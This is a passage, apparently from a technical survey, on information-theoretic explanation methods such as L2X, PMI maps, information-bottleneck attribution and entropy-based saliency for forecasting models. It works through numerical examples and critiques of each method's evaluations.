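Mutual information is an average over all inputs, but Chen and colleagues proved that the best rule can treat each input separately. For each one, it picks the features that leave the lowest average surprisal about the model's output. Suppose a classifier gives a picture a probability of 0.9 for "bird" and 0.1 for "not a bird". An observer who sees only the patch with the beak might put the probability of "bird" at 0.8, which leaves an average surprisal of 0.9 × log₂ (1/0.8) + 0.1 × log₂ (1/0.2), or 0.52 bits. An observer who sees only a patch of sky might put it at 0.5, which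 leaves 1 bit. If only one patch can be chosen, the rule picks the beak. Seeing the whole picture would leave 0.47 bits, only 0.05 less than the beak alone.

Nobody knows the 0.8 or the 0.5 in practice, because the classifier accepts only whole pictures. Chen and colleagues therefore train another network, the predictor, to guess the classifier's output from the selected features, with the rest set to zero. The predictor's average log-probability for the classifier's output can't exceed that of the true conditional probabilities, so it gives a lower bound on the mutual information, apart from a constant. Training raises this *variational* bound by adjusting the selector and the predictor together.

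The number of possible selections is also a problem, since there are 211,876 ways to choose 4 patches out of 49, and an all-or-nothing choice has no useful gradient for training. L2X addresses this with the *Gumbel-softmax trick*, which adds random noise to the selector's scores and converts them into weights between 0 and 1, most of them close to 0 or 1. It does this k times and keeps the largest weight each feature received. Once trained, the selector ranks the features of a new input in one pass, whereas LIME and SHAP run the model thousands of times.

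Chen and colleagues first tried L2X on four artificial tasks in which they knew the relevant features. It ranked those features better than gradients, SHAP, LIME and the other methods on two tasks and tied for best on a third. The fourth was easy for every method. They then tested it on three classifiers of real data by keeping only the features it selected, setting the rest to zero and running the classifier again. For film reviews, they also asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to guess the sentiment from the selected text.

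| Classifier | What L2X kept | Classifier's label unchanged | People's guess matched the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, convolutional network | 10 words | over 90% | 84.4% |
| Film reviews, recurrent network | 1 sentence | 84–85% | 77.4% |
| Handwritten 3s and 8s | 4 patches of 49 | 95.8% | not tested |

Guessing would match about half the time, since each task has two classes. The reviews averaged 231 words, so ten words are about 4% of a review of average length. The paper gives no such scores for rival methods on these tasks, so it is hard to judge whether four patches chosen by a simple gradient would also have reached 95.8%.

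People who read the whole review scored 83.3%, slightly less than people who saw the ten words. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the words help people understand the model. It may also mean that the selector had already evaluated the review for them, which is close to the objection other researchers raised in 2021.

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Personalized Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) changes the objective to the mutual information conditional on what the user already knows. If a doctor knows that a patient smokes, the feature "smoker" has no value as an explanation, however much the model relies on it. Bayesian surprise also depends on the observer in this way. Slides that Amazon Web Services (2025) presented at a computer vision conference still use L2X as an example of explanation by selecting a subset of features.

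### How many bits a patch adds

L2X selects features without giving each one a value, whereas pointwise mutual information does give each one a value. Suppose a classifier assigns a picture a 0.9 probability of being a bird, and the probability falls to 0.3 when the contents of one patch are unknown. That patch provides log₂ (0.9/0.3), or 1.58 bits, of evidence for "bird".

To estimate the probability of a class without a given patch, a program *marginalises out* the patch. It fills the hole with many contents that would be plausible there, runs the classifier on each version and averages the probabilities. *Information-Theoretic Visual Explanation for Black-Box Classifiers* (Yi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) does this for every patch of 8 by 8 pixels and calls the result a PMI map. A patch gets a negative value if the probability rises without it. If the probability of "bird" is 0.3 with a patch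 and 0.6 without it, the patch carries −1 bit.

Bayes' rule turns this into a statement about how common the patch is:

log [p(bird | patch, rest) / p(bird | rest)] = −log p(patch | rest) + log p(patch | bird, rest)

The right-hand side has the form of SUN's rarity and target terms, but the class replaces the search target and the classifier's probability replaces the searcher's belief. SUN scores each location by its own features, whereas a PMI map takes the rest of the image into account.

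Suppose that 1% of pictures with the same surroundings as the bird patch contain its pixels, so its rarity is 6.64 bits. A PMI of 1.58 bits then means that 3% of such pictures classified as birds contain those pixels, so the target term is log₂ 0.03, or −5.06 bits. SUN's remaining term, for location, corresponds to the probability of "bird" without the patch, and is log₂ 0.3, or −1.74 bits. Adding it to the PMI gives −0.15 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the classifier's original probability, 0.9.

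The equation also limits a patch's PMI to its self-information given its surroundings, because the target term is a log probability and can't exceed zero. If the surroundings predict a patch with probability 0.9, its PMI can't be above about 0.15 bits for any class. Rarity therefore only sets the maximum in a PMI map, and a rare patch unrelated to the class gets zero, whereas AIM and SUN's bottom-up map treat rarity itself as saliency.

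Yi and colleagues also produce a map that doesn't depend on a chosen class. Each patch's score is the KL divergence of the classifier's probabilities with the patch from its probabilities without it. If the only classes are "bird" and "not a bird", the patch above scores 0.9 × log₂ (0.9/0.3) + 0.1 × log₂ (0.1/0.7), or 1.15 bits. This is Itti and Baldi's surprise with the classes as the hypotheses, and Suermondt used the same quantity for expert systems in 1992. Yi and colleagues call it information gain, although it is unrelated to the score of that name for gaze models. They find it useful when no class is likely. For one photograph, the most probable classes were bassoon at 0.08, stethoscope at 0.07 and horn at 0.07, and the map was bright on the stethoscope.

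The positive and negative values in a PMI map can explain a classifier's mistakes. A classifier labelled a photograph of a parachute "balloon", and the map showed the orange fabric as evidence for a balloon and the ropes as evidence against one. In pictures that the classifier labelled "Band Aid", the evidence was the printed brand name, and erasing a couple of letters sharply lowered the probability of that label. For "swing", the person sitting on the swing was stronger evidence than the swing itself, because most training pictures of swings showed someone sitting on one.

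Yi and colleagues tested the maps by deleting pixels from 5,000 ImageNet pictures. Deleting the pixels with the highest PMI lowered the classifier's confidence faster, on average, than deleting those ranked highest by the other perturbation and masking methods they compared. Both kinds of map also passed the 2018 sanity checks.

The size of a value in bits depends on which measure a researcher picks. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, used the *weight of evidence*, which compares odds instead of probabilities. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3 without a patch, comparing probabilities gives the patch 1.58 bits. The odds fall from 9:1 to 3:7, a factor of 21, so the weight of evidence gives the same patch 4.39 bits. Both numbers are correct, but nobody should compare a map made with one measure to a map made with the other.

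### Noise inside the network

Covering patches one at a time took Zintgraf and colleagues 20 to 70 minutes per picture, depending on the network. *Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) instead restricts all parts of a picture at once, inside the network, and measures how much information still gets through.

Each layer of a network turns the previous layer's numbers, called *activations*, into new ones. Schulz and colleagues choose a layer near the middle, where each activation still belongs to a position in the picture, and mix every activation R with random noise ε:

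Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

The noise has the mean and variance that this activation usually has. If λ is 1, the activation passes unchanged, and if λ is 0, only noise passes. The weights of the trained network stay fixed. For each picture, the program adjusts the λ of every activation to minimise

classification loss + β × information

where β sets the price of a bit. Naftali Tishby and colleagues had introduced the underlying idea, the *information bottleneck*, in 2000.

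The information term is the KL divergence between the distribution of Z for this activation and the distribution of pure noise. If r is the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations, the cost is

½ [λ²r² + (1 − λ)² − 1 − ln (1 − λ)²]

in natural-log units, which one divides by ln 2 to get bits. Take an activation with r = 2 and replace half of it with noise. The formula gives ½ [1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.39] = 0.82, or 1.18 bits. An activation at its mean, with r = 0, costs 0.46 bits at the same setting. Pure noise costs nothing. An activation without noise would cost infinitely many bits, because an exact continuous number can hold unlimited detail, so the program starts at λ = 0.993, where the activation with r = 2 costs 9.35 bits. It then lowers λ wherever the classification can spare the information.

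The 1.18 bits is an upper limit. The average of these estimates over all pictures is never less than the true mutual information between the activation and what gets through. For example, if an activation follows a bell curve and λ is always 0.5, the average estimate is 0.64 bits and the true mutual information is 0.5 bits. The program also adds the estimates for separate activations as if they were independent, which counts the same information more than once when several activations carry it.

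The program makes a map by adding the bits of all the activations at each position and enlarging the result to the size of the picture. In a photograph of monkeys in a tree, the faces got up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree almost none.

Schulz and colleagues say that this gives a guarantee that other attribution methods lack. If a region has zero bits, only noise passes there, so the network doesn't need that region to classify the picture. They add that the network may still use the region without added noise. In the picture with two horses, the program can save bits by replacing one horse with noise, and the map will then be zero on a horse that normally affects the score. A zero also refers to a position in the middle layer, where each activation summarises a sizeable patch of the picture. A neighbouring activation can therefore still carry information about the pixels under the zero.

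The penalty weight β also affects every value. When Schulz and colleagues set it high enough, the program discarded everything and the probability of the correct class fell to zero. Bits are an absolute unit, but two maps in bits are comparable only if they used a similar β.

They offer two versions. One fits λ to each picture, which takes 100 runs of the network. The other trains a small additional network, with a design taken from the gaze-prediction model Deep Gaze I, to predict λ in a single pass. They compared both with ten baselines on VGG-16 and ResNet-50, two convolutional networks from the mid-2010s. The table shows some of the results. The removal score is the difference between two deletion curves that BiCAM's test also used, and higher is better. The box score is the share of the map's n brightest pixels that lie inside the box around the object, where n is the number of pixels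 in the box.

| Method | Removal, ResNet-50 | Removal, VGG-16 | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.424 | 0.453 | 0.372 | 0.396 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.502 | 0.455 | 0.439 | 0.399 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.541 | 0.517 | 0.465 | 0.399 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.577 | 0.576 | 0.468 | 0.419 |
| Bottleneck, fitted to each picture | 0.571 | 0.585 | 0.620 | 0.593 |
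| Bottleneck, additional network | 0.536 | 0.536 | 0.484 | 0.437 |

The removal scores don't show whether the bottleneck or Guided Grad-CAM is better. Schulz and colleagues tuned their own settings on the removal score and left the other methods at their designers' suggested settings, so a small lead on that score is weak evidence for their method. Guided Grad-CAM had failed the randomisation test in 2018, which suggests that a map can get a high removal score even if it barely depends on the network's weights. The bottleneck map did change in that test, and its similarity to the original fell by about 0.4 once the researchers randomised the last layer.

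The lead on the box score is much larger, 0.152 over the best baseline on both networks. It shows that the bottleneck is good at finding objects, but not that its maps are faithful to the network.

### Two inputs at once

A *vision-language model* takes a picture and text and writes a reply. In the common LLaVA design, an encoder turns the picture into a series of tokens, which a language model processes along with the words of the prompt. *VIB-Probe* (2026) applies an information bottleneck to the model's attention heads, the units in each layer that combine information from different tokens. It takes the heads' outputs before the layer mixes them, then compresses them into a representation that keeps as much information as possible about a target and as little as possible about everything else.

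The method aims to detect hallucinations, replies that describe something that isn't in the picture. Its bottleneck has the same two terms as Schulz and colleagues', but it restricts the model's internal signals and doesn't divide the bits among places in the picture. A successful detector would show that signals in the heads can indicate a false reply, but unlike an attribution map, it wouldn't show which parts of the picture influenced the reply.

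When a model receives both a picture and a prompt, an explanation of its output should also identify which of them supplied the information. An *information decomposition* splits the information that two sources give about an outcome into the part available from either source, the parts available from only one, and the part available only from both together. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this kind of analysis to models that combine pictures and text. If a user asks what colour the banana in a photograph is, the question already suggests yellow, so a correct answer is weak evidence that the model used the photograph.

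Maps that score one part at a time miss shared information, as with the two horses, and count joint information twice. Suppose a lamp is lit when exactly one of two switches is on. Someone who knows the position of only one switch has an even chance of guessing whether the lamp is lit, so learning the position of the other provides 1 bit. Each switch therefore scores 1 bit, for a total of 2 bits, although there is only 1 bit to learn about the lamp.

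### A selector that gives away the answer

L2X trains its selector and predictor together, which allows unintended coordination between them. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) trained L2X to recognise handwritten digits from a single pixel, and the predictor reached 96.0% accuracy. The pixel's brightness alone can't explain that accuracy. It is nearly always close to black or white, so it gives about 1 bit, while picking one digit out of ten takes 3.32 bits.

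The information came from the choice of pixel. The selector sees the whole picture, so it can recognise a 7 and pick a position that the predictor learns to read as 7. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 positions, so the choice of one can carry up to 9.61 bits. Jethani and colleagues proved that this encoding is optimal for methods that train the selector and predictor together and penalise each extra feature. These methods never need to select more than one feature if the input determines the class and there are at least as many features as classes.

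EVAL-X, a separate evaluator designed to detect the problem, is trained on pictures with about half the pixels hidden at random. Random hiding carries no code, so EVAL-X can learn only from the pixels that remain. REAL-X, introduced with EVAL-X as a replacement for L2X, trains its predictor on random selections in the same way, while its selector learns to choose features for that predictor. The table gives the accuracy on digits. INVASE resembles L2X but penalises the number of features instead of fixing it, and BASE-X is a version of REAL-X that trains the predictor and selector jointly.

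| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

BASE-X and REAL-X differ mainly in how they train the predictor, so the gap between their results is good evidence that joint training causes the problem. On chest X-rays, L2X scored 75.0% at detecting an enlarged heart with its own predictor and 54.0% with EVAL-X. Guessing would score about 50%.

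Two radiologists ranked the methods on 50 of these X-rays by whether the selected regions were enough for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last at 3.57. Jethani and colleagues trained all the methods on the true diagnoses rather than on an existing classifier's outputs. The ranking therefore shows that REAL-X finds medically sensible regions, but it doesn't test whether REAL-X would expose a classifier that relied on something else.

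Joint training can also produce explanations that omit a feature that determines which other features matter. In an emergency department, for example, a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, might determine whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of death. The selector can use the troponin result to choose which scan to show without showing the result itself. In artificial data sets with such a feature, L2X selected it between 24% and 62% of the time, and REAL-X always did. REAL-X also selected more irrelevant features than INVASE. In one data set, they made up 10.7% of REAL-X's selections and 1.3% of INVASE's.

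The objection applies less directly to Chen and colleagues' published results. They measured accuracy by giving the selected features to the original classifier, which had never trained with the selector and so couldn't have learned a code. The people they tested on Mechanical Turk hadn't learned one either.

A selector can still reveal the classifier's label without using a code. Suppose a review contains the words "brilliant" and "boring", and the classifier labels it positive. A selector that has processed the whole review can pick "brilliant" and leave out "boring", and readers of the selection will guess the label. This could explain why people did better with ten words than with the full text. EVAL-X would probably not penalize this selection, because "brilliant" does predict a positive review, even though the selection misleads readers about how mixed the evidence was.

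### What stands in for a missing patch

Every method in this section replaces the missing information with something, and the number of bits depends on the replacement. In the bird example, plausible fillings lowered the probability from 0.9 to 0.3, which gave 1.58 bits. With the same patch and classifier, a grey square might lower it to 0.1 and give 3.17 bits, and a blurred copy of the patch might lower it only to 0.6 and give 0.58 bits. Researchers have to choose which collection the filling comes from, just as those modelling human attention had to choose which collection to count features in.

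Unrealistic fillings can even reverse a map, so that the background scores higher than the object. Yi and colleagues show a photograph of a bird that a classifier labelled "ptarmigan" with a probability of 0.44. The probability fell to 0.16 when they replaced a piece of the background with random samples from a bell-curve distribution, but only to 0.19 when they did the same to the bird. The background therefore carried 1.46 bits and the bird 1.21. The filled pictures looked like nothing in the classifier's training data, and this alone lowered its confidence.

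The simplest way to marginalise a patch, used in earlier work, is to replace it with patches from the same position in other images, which ignores the surrounding pixels. Zintgraf and colleagues instead drew the replacement from a Gaussian distribution that depended on those pixels. In their examples, the simpler method made pixels look important even when neighbouring pixels predicted them easily, and the new method's maps concentrated more on the object.

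Yi and colleagues replaced the bell curve with a neural network, trained on the classifier's own training pictures, that generates the contents of an 8 by 8 patch from the 24 by 24 area around it. With these fillings, changing the background of the ptarmigan picture hardly affected the probability. Across the 5,000 test pictures, the maps also did better in the deletion test than maps made with the bell curve, noise, black or the patch's average colour. The deletion test also needs a filling, so they ran it once with grey and once with contents from a different generative network. The PMI maps did better than the rival methods both times.

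Realistic fillings can also hide features that a classifier relies on. Suppose a classifier recognises horses by the copyright tag, and a program removes one 8 by 8 patch in the middle of the tag. A good generator will restore the missing letters from the letters around them, so the classifier's probability won't change and the patch will get close to zero bits, as will every other patch of the tag. As before, a patch can't carry more bits than its surroundings leave uncertain. Removing larger patches would reveal the tag. Yi and colleagues say that the best patch size differs from picture to picture, but a user who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to try one size over another.

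Schulz and colleagues avoid filling in pixels, but they fill in activations with noise instead. The noise matches the mean and variance of each activation separately. Real activations vary together, so a layer full of independent noise may still be unlike anything the later layers received in training.

ROAR, a benchmark by Sara Hooker and colleagues, instead removes the marked pixels from the whole data set and trains a new classifier on the result, so that the altered pictures are no longer unfamiliar. But Jethani and colleagues point out that if the positions of the removed pixels encode the answer, the new classifier can learn to read it from them.

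EVAL-X tries to avoid both problems by training its evaluator only on images with randomly removed pixels. This works best when the selections resemble the random ones. When each of 784 pixels is kept with probability one half, the evaluator trains on images with about 392 visible pixels, give or take 30, and almost never on an image with one. Part of the fall from 96.0% to 11.4% may therefore come from giving the evaluator unfamiliar input. The criticism of L2X still holds, because a single pixel couldn't have identified the digit. For selections of intermediate size, such as a few dozen pixels, it is harder to tell how much of a low score comes from the selector and how much from the evaluator.

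## The perceptual definition applied to forecasting models, 2022 to 2026

A time series supplies many complete inputs to compare, so an explanation of a forecasting model doesn't have to invent fillings for hidden parts. One can compare the model's prediction from data up to noon with its prediction from data up to a minute past noon. In 2022, Raman and colleagues, including Loog, used such comparisons to build a saliency map over time with Loog's formula. A longer version, which they presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023, added tests on real recordings.

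Raman and colleagues treat the forecasting model as an observer. A moment is salient if observing it changes the model's uncertainty about a future that the user has chosen. In their example, two pedestrians walk straight towards each other. Each could step left or right, so the model's forecast of how they will pass is uncertain. Once one of them steps aside, most of that uncertainty disappears, so that step is the salient moment. The resulting attribution map uses a formula from the study of perceptual saliency.

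### The speed at which uncertainty changes

The method works with any model that predicts a probability distribution over future values. The user picks a future window, such as the seconds in which the pedestrians pass each other. A program gives the model a shorter stretch of earlier data, the observed window, and computes the differential entropy h of the forecast for the future window. It repeats this calculation as it slides the observed window forward one step at a time, producing a curve of entropy over time. Finally, it uses the entropy as the feature in Loog's formula, S = det(JᵀJ).

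With time as the only dimension and entropy as the only feature, S is the square of a slope, as it was for brightness along a strip:

S(t) = (dh/dt)²

If the pedestrian is equally likely to go left or right and the two paths don't overlap, the forecast has 1 bit more entropy before the choice than after it. If the entropy falls by 1 bit in a single step, S is 1 at that step. If the pedestrian drifts aside over four steps and the entropy falls by 0.25 bits at each, S is 0.0625 at each step and 0.25 in total, a quarter of its value when the same decision happens in one step.

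The formula doesn't show how rare an entropy value is among the windows, as a measure of rarity should. Suppose the entropy is 5 bits for 60 windows and then 3 bits for the next 40. Counting how often each value occurs gives each of the first 60 windows 0.74 bits of self-information and each of the last 40 windows 1.32 bits, so the last 40 are equally salient. The formula gives zero everywhere except at the jump. The results differ because the entropy values recur, as brightness did on the strip with eight ramps.

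The formula's result is more useful for explaining a forecast, but the link to human perception doesn't justify it, since rarity would have picked out different moments. The simpler justification is that S is the square of the speed at which the model's uncertainty changes.

### Computing the entropy

Forecasting models often predict a Gaussian distribution, whose entropy has an exact formula:

h = ½ log₂ [(2πe)ᵈ det(K)]

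Here d is the number of predicted values and K is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely each value is spread and how the values vary together. If a model treats the values as independent, as many do, the entropy is the sum of log₂ σ over all the values, plus a constant, where σ is a value's standard deviation. Halving any one σ lowers the entropy by 1 bit, however important that value is and whether σ falls from 10 metres to 5 or from 1 centimetre to half a centimetre.

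*Autoregressive* models predict one future step at a time. They draw a random value from the distribution for the first step, feed it back in to predict the second step, and so on. For two steps, the exact entropy is

h(Y₁, Y₂) = h(Y₁) + h(Y₂ | Y₁)

The last term is an average over every value Y₁ could take, but a single run of the model gives the entropy of Y₂ for only the value drawn. Raman and colleagues' simpler option adds up the entropies from a single run. They argue that the internal state of a well-trained model already holds the relevant information from the other steps, so one run gives a reasonable estimate.

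However, that state depends on the value drawn. Suppose a pedestrian is equally likely to step left, towards open pavement, or right, towards a crowd, and that uncertainty about the following step is 1 bit on the left and 3 bits on the right. The correct average is 2 bits, but a single run gives either 1 or 3. Two neighbouring windows with identical forecasts could then differ by 2 bits by chance, which makes S equal to 4, four times its value for the pedestrian's decision. Averaging over many runs would fix this but take longer. Raman and colleagues suggest sampling mainly for distributions whose entropy has no convenient formula.

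### A nod in a simulated conversation

Nobody knows which moments in a real conversation should count as salient, so the researchers first simulated a conversation. For each person in each frame, the data include the head's orientation as a quaternion (four numbers that encode a rotation) and whether the person is speaking. A listener who wants to speak nods, then takes over. The turn passes round the group once clockwise and once anticlockwise, so before anyone nods, the next speaker could be the person on either side of the current one.

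The future window ran from frame 183 to frame 228 and contained a change of speaker. The researchers slid a 30-frame observed window one frame at a time over the 100 frames before the change, which gives 71 positions. The nod that settled who would speak next began at frame 138.

The paper starts with a perfect forecaster. For each observed window, a Gaussian was fitted to the futures that could follow it in the simulation, with the standard deviation set to 10⁻¹⁰ when only one future was possible. The saliency map highlighted frames 138 and 139, and its values fell once the nod was under way. The paper describes this result as full accuracy.

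The simulated nod is a weak test. The future becomes certain when the nod begins, and the forecaster knows every possible future, so the entropy has to fall at that moment. The result confirms that the calculation works as the researchers intended on one event, but not that entropy is the right thing to measure. The height of the peak is also arbitrary, because it depends on how small a standard deviation remains once the future is certain. If a feature's standard deviation is 0.05 while two futures are possible, reducing it to 10⁻¹⁰ lowers the entropy by 28.9 bits, and reducing it to 0.001 lowers it by 5.6 bits.

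A sliding window can also create peaks, because it drops the oldest frame whenever it adds a new one. If the nod lasted ten frames, a window ending at frame 177 would no longer contain any of it. Unless something else indicated the next speaker, a forecaster given only that window would become uncertain again, and the map would show a second peak when nothing had happened. The published plots cover only about frames 130 to 150, so they can't show whether this occurred.

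The researchers then used the simulated data to train a Social Process model, a neural network they had designed to forecast how people in a group behave. The map was again higher at the true frames, but its peak was on the order of 0.0005, compared with about 20 for the perfect forecaster. A peak this small can still mark the right frames if the rest of the map varies even less. Twenty frames from one conversation are too few to tell how often a user who didn't know about the nod would pick the right moment.

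For comparison, Raman and colleagues ran Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and two fast approximations of SHAP, DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP. None of these methods can explain an output that is a whole distribution, so the researchers applied each one separately to the predicted mean and standard deviation of every feature at every future frame, and averaged the scores over the features at each observed frame. They report that none of the methods captured the nod, and they say that the comparisons are not fair.

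Averaging alone could have hidden the nod, since scores of 0.5 for one feature and −0.5 for another average to zero. These methods also measure something different, which is how much each input within one observed window contributed to the output.

### Leaving a group and turning a bus

The first real case used MatchNMingle, recordings of 92 people at a cocktail party. A Social Process model forecast the direction of people's heads and bodies and who was speaking, once a second. The researchers picked three seconds in which someone left a conversation and slid a five-second window over the 20 seconds before. Saliency was highest when the person about to leave turned away from the group in sweeping glances. The researchers hypothesized that looking away from a group's shared space predicts leaving it, which agrees with earlier research on how people end conversations.

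The second case used driving scenes from the nuScenes data set and a forecasting model called Trajectron++. At a junction, the map highlighted the moment when the model became more confident that a bus would turn instead of going straight. At the same moment, the model became more certain that the car carrying the camera would slow down, as another vehicle came in from the left. Raman and colleagues suggest using the map this way to check whether a model's forecasts make sense.

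The paper's main text has one example from each data set, and an appendix adds two from the party and one from the road. In one of the added party examples, the salient moment came when a person looked away and their partner then left. In the other, a person suddenly stopped nodding and looking at the speakers before leaving. In the added driving scene, the map marked the moment when the silver car and the camera car slowed down, which helped the model predict that a black car would complete its turn.

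All five examples match expectations, but the researchers chose the events. People at parties often glance away and stay where they are. Testing the hypothesis would require counting those glances too, and testing the map would require counting its peaks when nothing followed. The researchers criticise other saliency maps because people judge them by whether they look right, yet their own evidence from these real cases relies on the same judgement. They also did not run the 2018 sanity checks.

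The map was much faster to compute than DeepSHAP. For the party example, the map took 52 milliseconds, while DeepSHAP took 13.5 minutes to explain the predicted mean alone. For the driving example, the map took 2.5 seconds and DeepSHAP took 26.3 minutes.

### Explanation as comparison

Raman and colleagues base their idea of an explanation on a 2019 review by the computer scientist Tim Miller, who drew on philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. Miller argued that explanations are *contrastive*, meaning that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else. He sorted questions by the reasoning they need:

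| Question | Reasoning | How one answers it |
|---|---|---|
| What? | Associative | Infer which unobserved events could have occurred, given the observed ones |
| How? | Interventionist | Simulate a change in the situation and see whether the event still happens |
| Why? | Counterfactual | Simulate other causes and see whether the event still happens |

Raman and colleagues classify attention weights and models with built-in trend components as associative, because they describe one forecast made from one window. Maps that alter the input come closer to explaining why the model made a forecast, but the altered inputs may be impossible. For example, replacing part of a walker's path with values from elsewhere may make the walker seem to jump several metres in a fraction of a second. The new method compares forecasts from windows that actually occurred, to test whether the model's forecast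 would contain different information if the model had seen a different window.

Miller noted that "counterfactual" has two meanings. In the study of causes, it means what would have happened without the cause, while in a contrastive explanation it means the outcome that didn't occur. Raman and colleagues use the second meaning. The outcome in their case is the amount of uncertainty in a forecast, so their comparison gives information about the model but not directly about the party guests.

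For this reason they call salient moments only "candidate causes". The map marks a time, not a feature or a person. While one guest glanced away, another may have laughed or turned round, and someone has to watch the video to decide which of these mattered. The glance may also help the model predict a departure without causing it. A guest who has already decided to leave may look around for someone else to talk to. The decision then causes both the glance and the departure, and distracting a guest wouldn't make them leave.

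Two neighbouring real windows can differ in many ways at once, so comparing them may not isolate a single change, as an altered input can. Raman and colleagues leave the isolation of single changes to a second step, in which a specialist tests the candidates in controlled experiments. They warn that skipping this step in health care could lead to prejudice against certain behaviours or to misdiagnosis.

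### Changes of forecast that leave the map at zero

Suppose a model forecasts how far a bus will be from the centre of its lane, in metres. Its first forecast is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or N(0, 1). One step later the forecast is N(5, 1), so the expected position is now 5 metres to the left. The entropy is 2.05 bits both times, so the map gives that step a saliency of zero even though the forecast has shifted by 5 metres. The KL divergence of the new forecast from the old one is 25/2 nats, or 18 bits.

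Entropy does not change when a forecast moves from N(0, 1) to N(5, 1), which is a serious gap in a method meant to explain why a model forecast a particular future. Raman and colleagues have a partial defence, because they claim only that a change in the model's information makes a moment salient, and they allow that other moments may be salient in other senses. But such a move surely is a change in the model's information about the future.

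They list the same property as an advantage, since h(Y + c) = h(Y) means that shifting a forecast by c leaves the map unchanged. This is an advantage when c is the same for every window, for example when someone measures distances from the kerb instead of the centre of the lane. The KL divergence is also unchanged by such a shift, but it does change when the forecast shifts from one window to the next.

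The formula squares the slope, so it also treats gains and losses of certainty alike. S is 1 if a new car enters the junction and raises the entropy by 1 bit, and it is also 1 if the bus commits to its turn and lowers the entropy by 1 bit. This fits the definition, which refers to any change in uncertainty, but a user would want to know whether uncertainty rose or fell. Plotting the slope without squaring it would show this.

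The map also depends on the scale of the forecast variable. Suppose a model forecasts a price between 100 and 120, and one step later a price between 200 and 240, with every value in each range equally likely. The entropy rises by 1 bit, from log₂ 20 to log₂ 40, so S is 1. If the model forecasts the logarithm of the price instead, the two ranges are equally wide and S is 0.

Raman and colleagues show that a change of units alone leaves the map unchanged. But converting head movements from angles in degrees to quaternions is nonlinear, like taking logarithms, so the choice between these formats could affect the map.

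Saliency can rise simply because the future window is getting closer. If a person's steps are random and independent, the variance of their forecast position is proportional to the number of steps ahead. The entropy then falls by 0.037 bits between 20 and 19 steps before the window, and by 0.5 bits between two steps and one. S is more than 180 times as high at the later step, although nothing special happened there. A user comparing moments would need to subtract this trend.

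A model that always predicts the same spread, as some simple forecasters do, gets a map of zeros however much its forecasts move.

Itti and Baldi's Bayesian surprise would avoid some of these problems if the possible futures served as the hypotheses. Its value at each step would be the KL divergence of the new forecast from the old one. This would be 1 bit when the pedestrian steps aside, the same as the drop in entropy, but 18 bits for the bus. It also wouldn't depend on the scale. But it can exaggerate tiny shifts in very confident forecasts. If the standard deviation is 0.1 millimetres, a shift of 1 millimetre gives 72 bits.

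### Measuring the shift in the forecast

*What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) had already introduced a method based on this divergence, FIT, which scores each new reading by how much of the shift in a model's prediction it explains. The score is the KL divergence of the new prediction from the previous one, minus the divergence that remains when the scored reading is the only new one given to the model.

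Suppose new readings of a patient's heart rate and blood pressure move a forecast from N(0, 1) to N(5, 1), a shift of 18.0 bits. The heart rate alone would have moved it to N(4, 1), leaving 0.7 bits unexplained, so FIT gives the heart rate a score of 17.3 bits. The blood pressure alone would have moved it to N(1, 1), leaving 11.5 bits unexplained, so its score is 6.5 bits. FIT therefore identifies which feature moved the forecast, as well as when. It needs a second model to generate plausible values for the withheld reading, which brings back the problem of fillings.

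Tonekaboni and colleagues tested FIT on simulated data where they knew which readings determined the outcome. In one task, the outcome depended on a different feature in each of two hidden states. FIT identified the important readings with an AUC of 0.798, compared with 0.565 for the next-best method, Integrated Gradients. On a simpler task, where a single spike in one feature determined the outcome, most methods scored above 0.9. These tasks had binary outcomes, so they don't show how well FIT would explain a forecast of continuous movement.

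### Dividing the uncertainty among the inputs

No known study has independently tested or extended Raman and colleagues' method. The closest recent work, *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* (Koenen, Battistin and colleagues, 2026), also uses the entropy of a forecast, but to identify which inputs caused it. It subtracts the average entropy over all inputs from the entropy of one forecast and divides the difference among the input features with Shapley values. A positive value means that a feature makes this forecast more uncertain than usual.

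They point out that the entropy of a Gaussian doesn't depend on its mean, so a feature that affects only the mean gets a value of zero. This matches the case of the bus, but it is less of a problem here because the method claims only to explain uncertainty, and ordinary SHAP can explain the predicted mean.

They are mainly concerned with forecasts of several steps, whose errors may be linked. In a test with four future steps and four features, one feature changed only the correlation between the steps. Its contribution was zero when they scored each step separately, but it was the largest negative contribution when they scored each step given the previous ones. Raman and colleagues' map also misses such effects when a forecast treats its values as independent. If two Gaussian values have a correlation of 0.92, their joint entropy is 1.35 bits lower than the sum of their separate entropies.

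Koenen and colleagues also explained forecasts of bicycle rentals for eight two-hour blocks of a day. For one weekend, the temperature at 6 a.m. lowered the uncertainty of the whole forecast but strengthened the dependence between the blocks. For autoregressive models, they average the entropy of each step over many sampled futures, which is more careful than adding up the step entropies from a single run.

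### A bottleneck for attribution and counterfactuals

Other researchers use "counterfactual" for an altered input that would have changed a model's output. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) combine this kind of counterfactual with attribution in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*. Their method, TimeX++, explains models that classify time series, for example into two types of heart recording, but it doesn't explain forecasts.

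Like Schulz and colleagues' method for pictures, TimeX++ uses an information bottleneck. If X is the series, X′ the part it keeps and Y the model's label, the aim is to minimise

I(X; X′) − α I(X′; Y)

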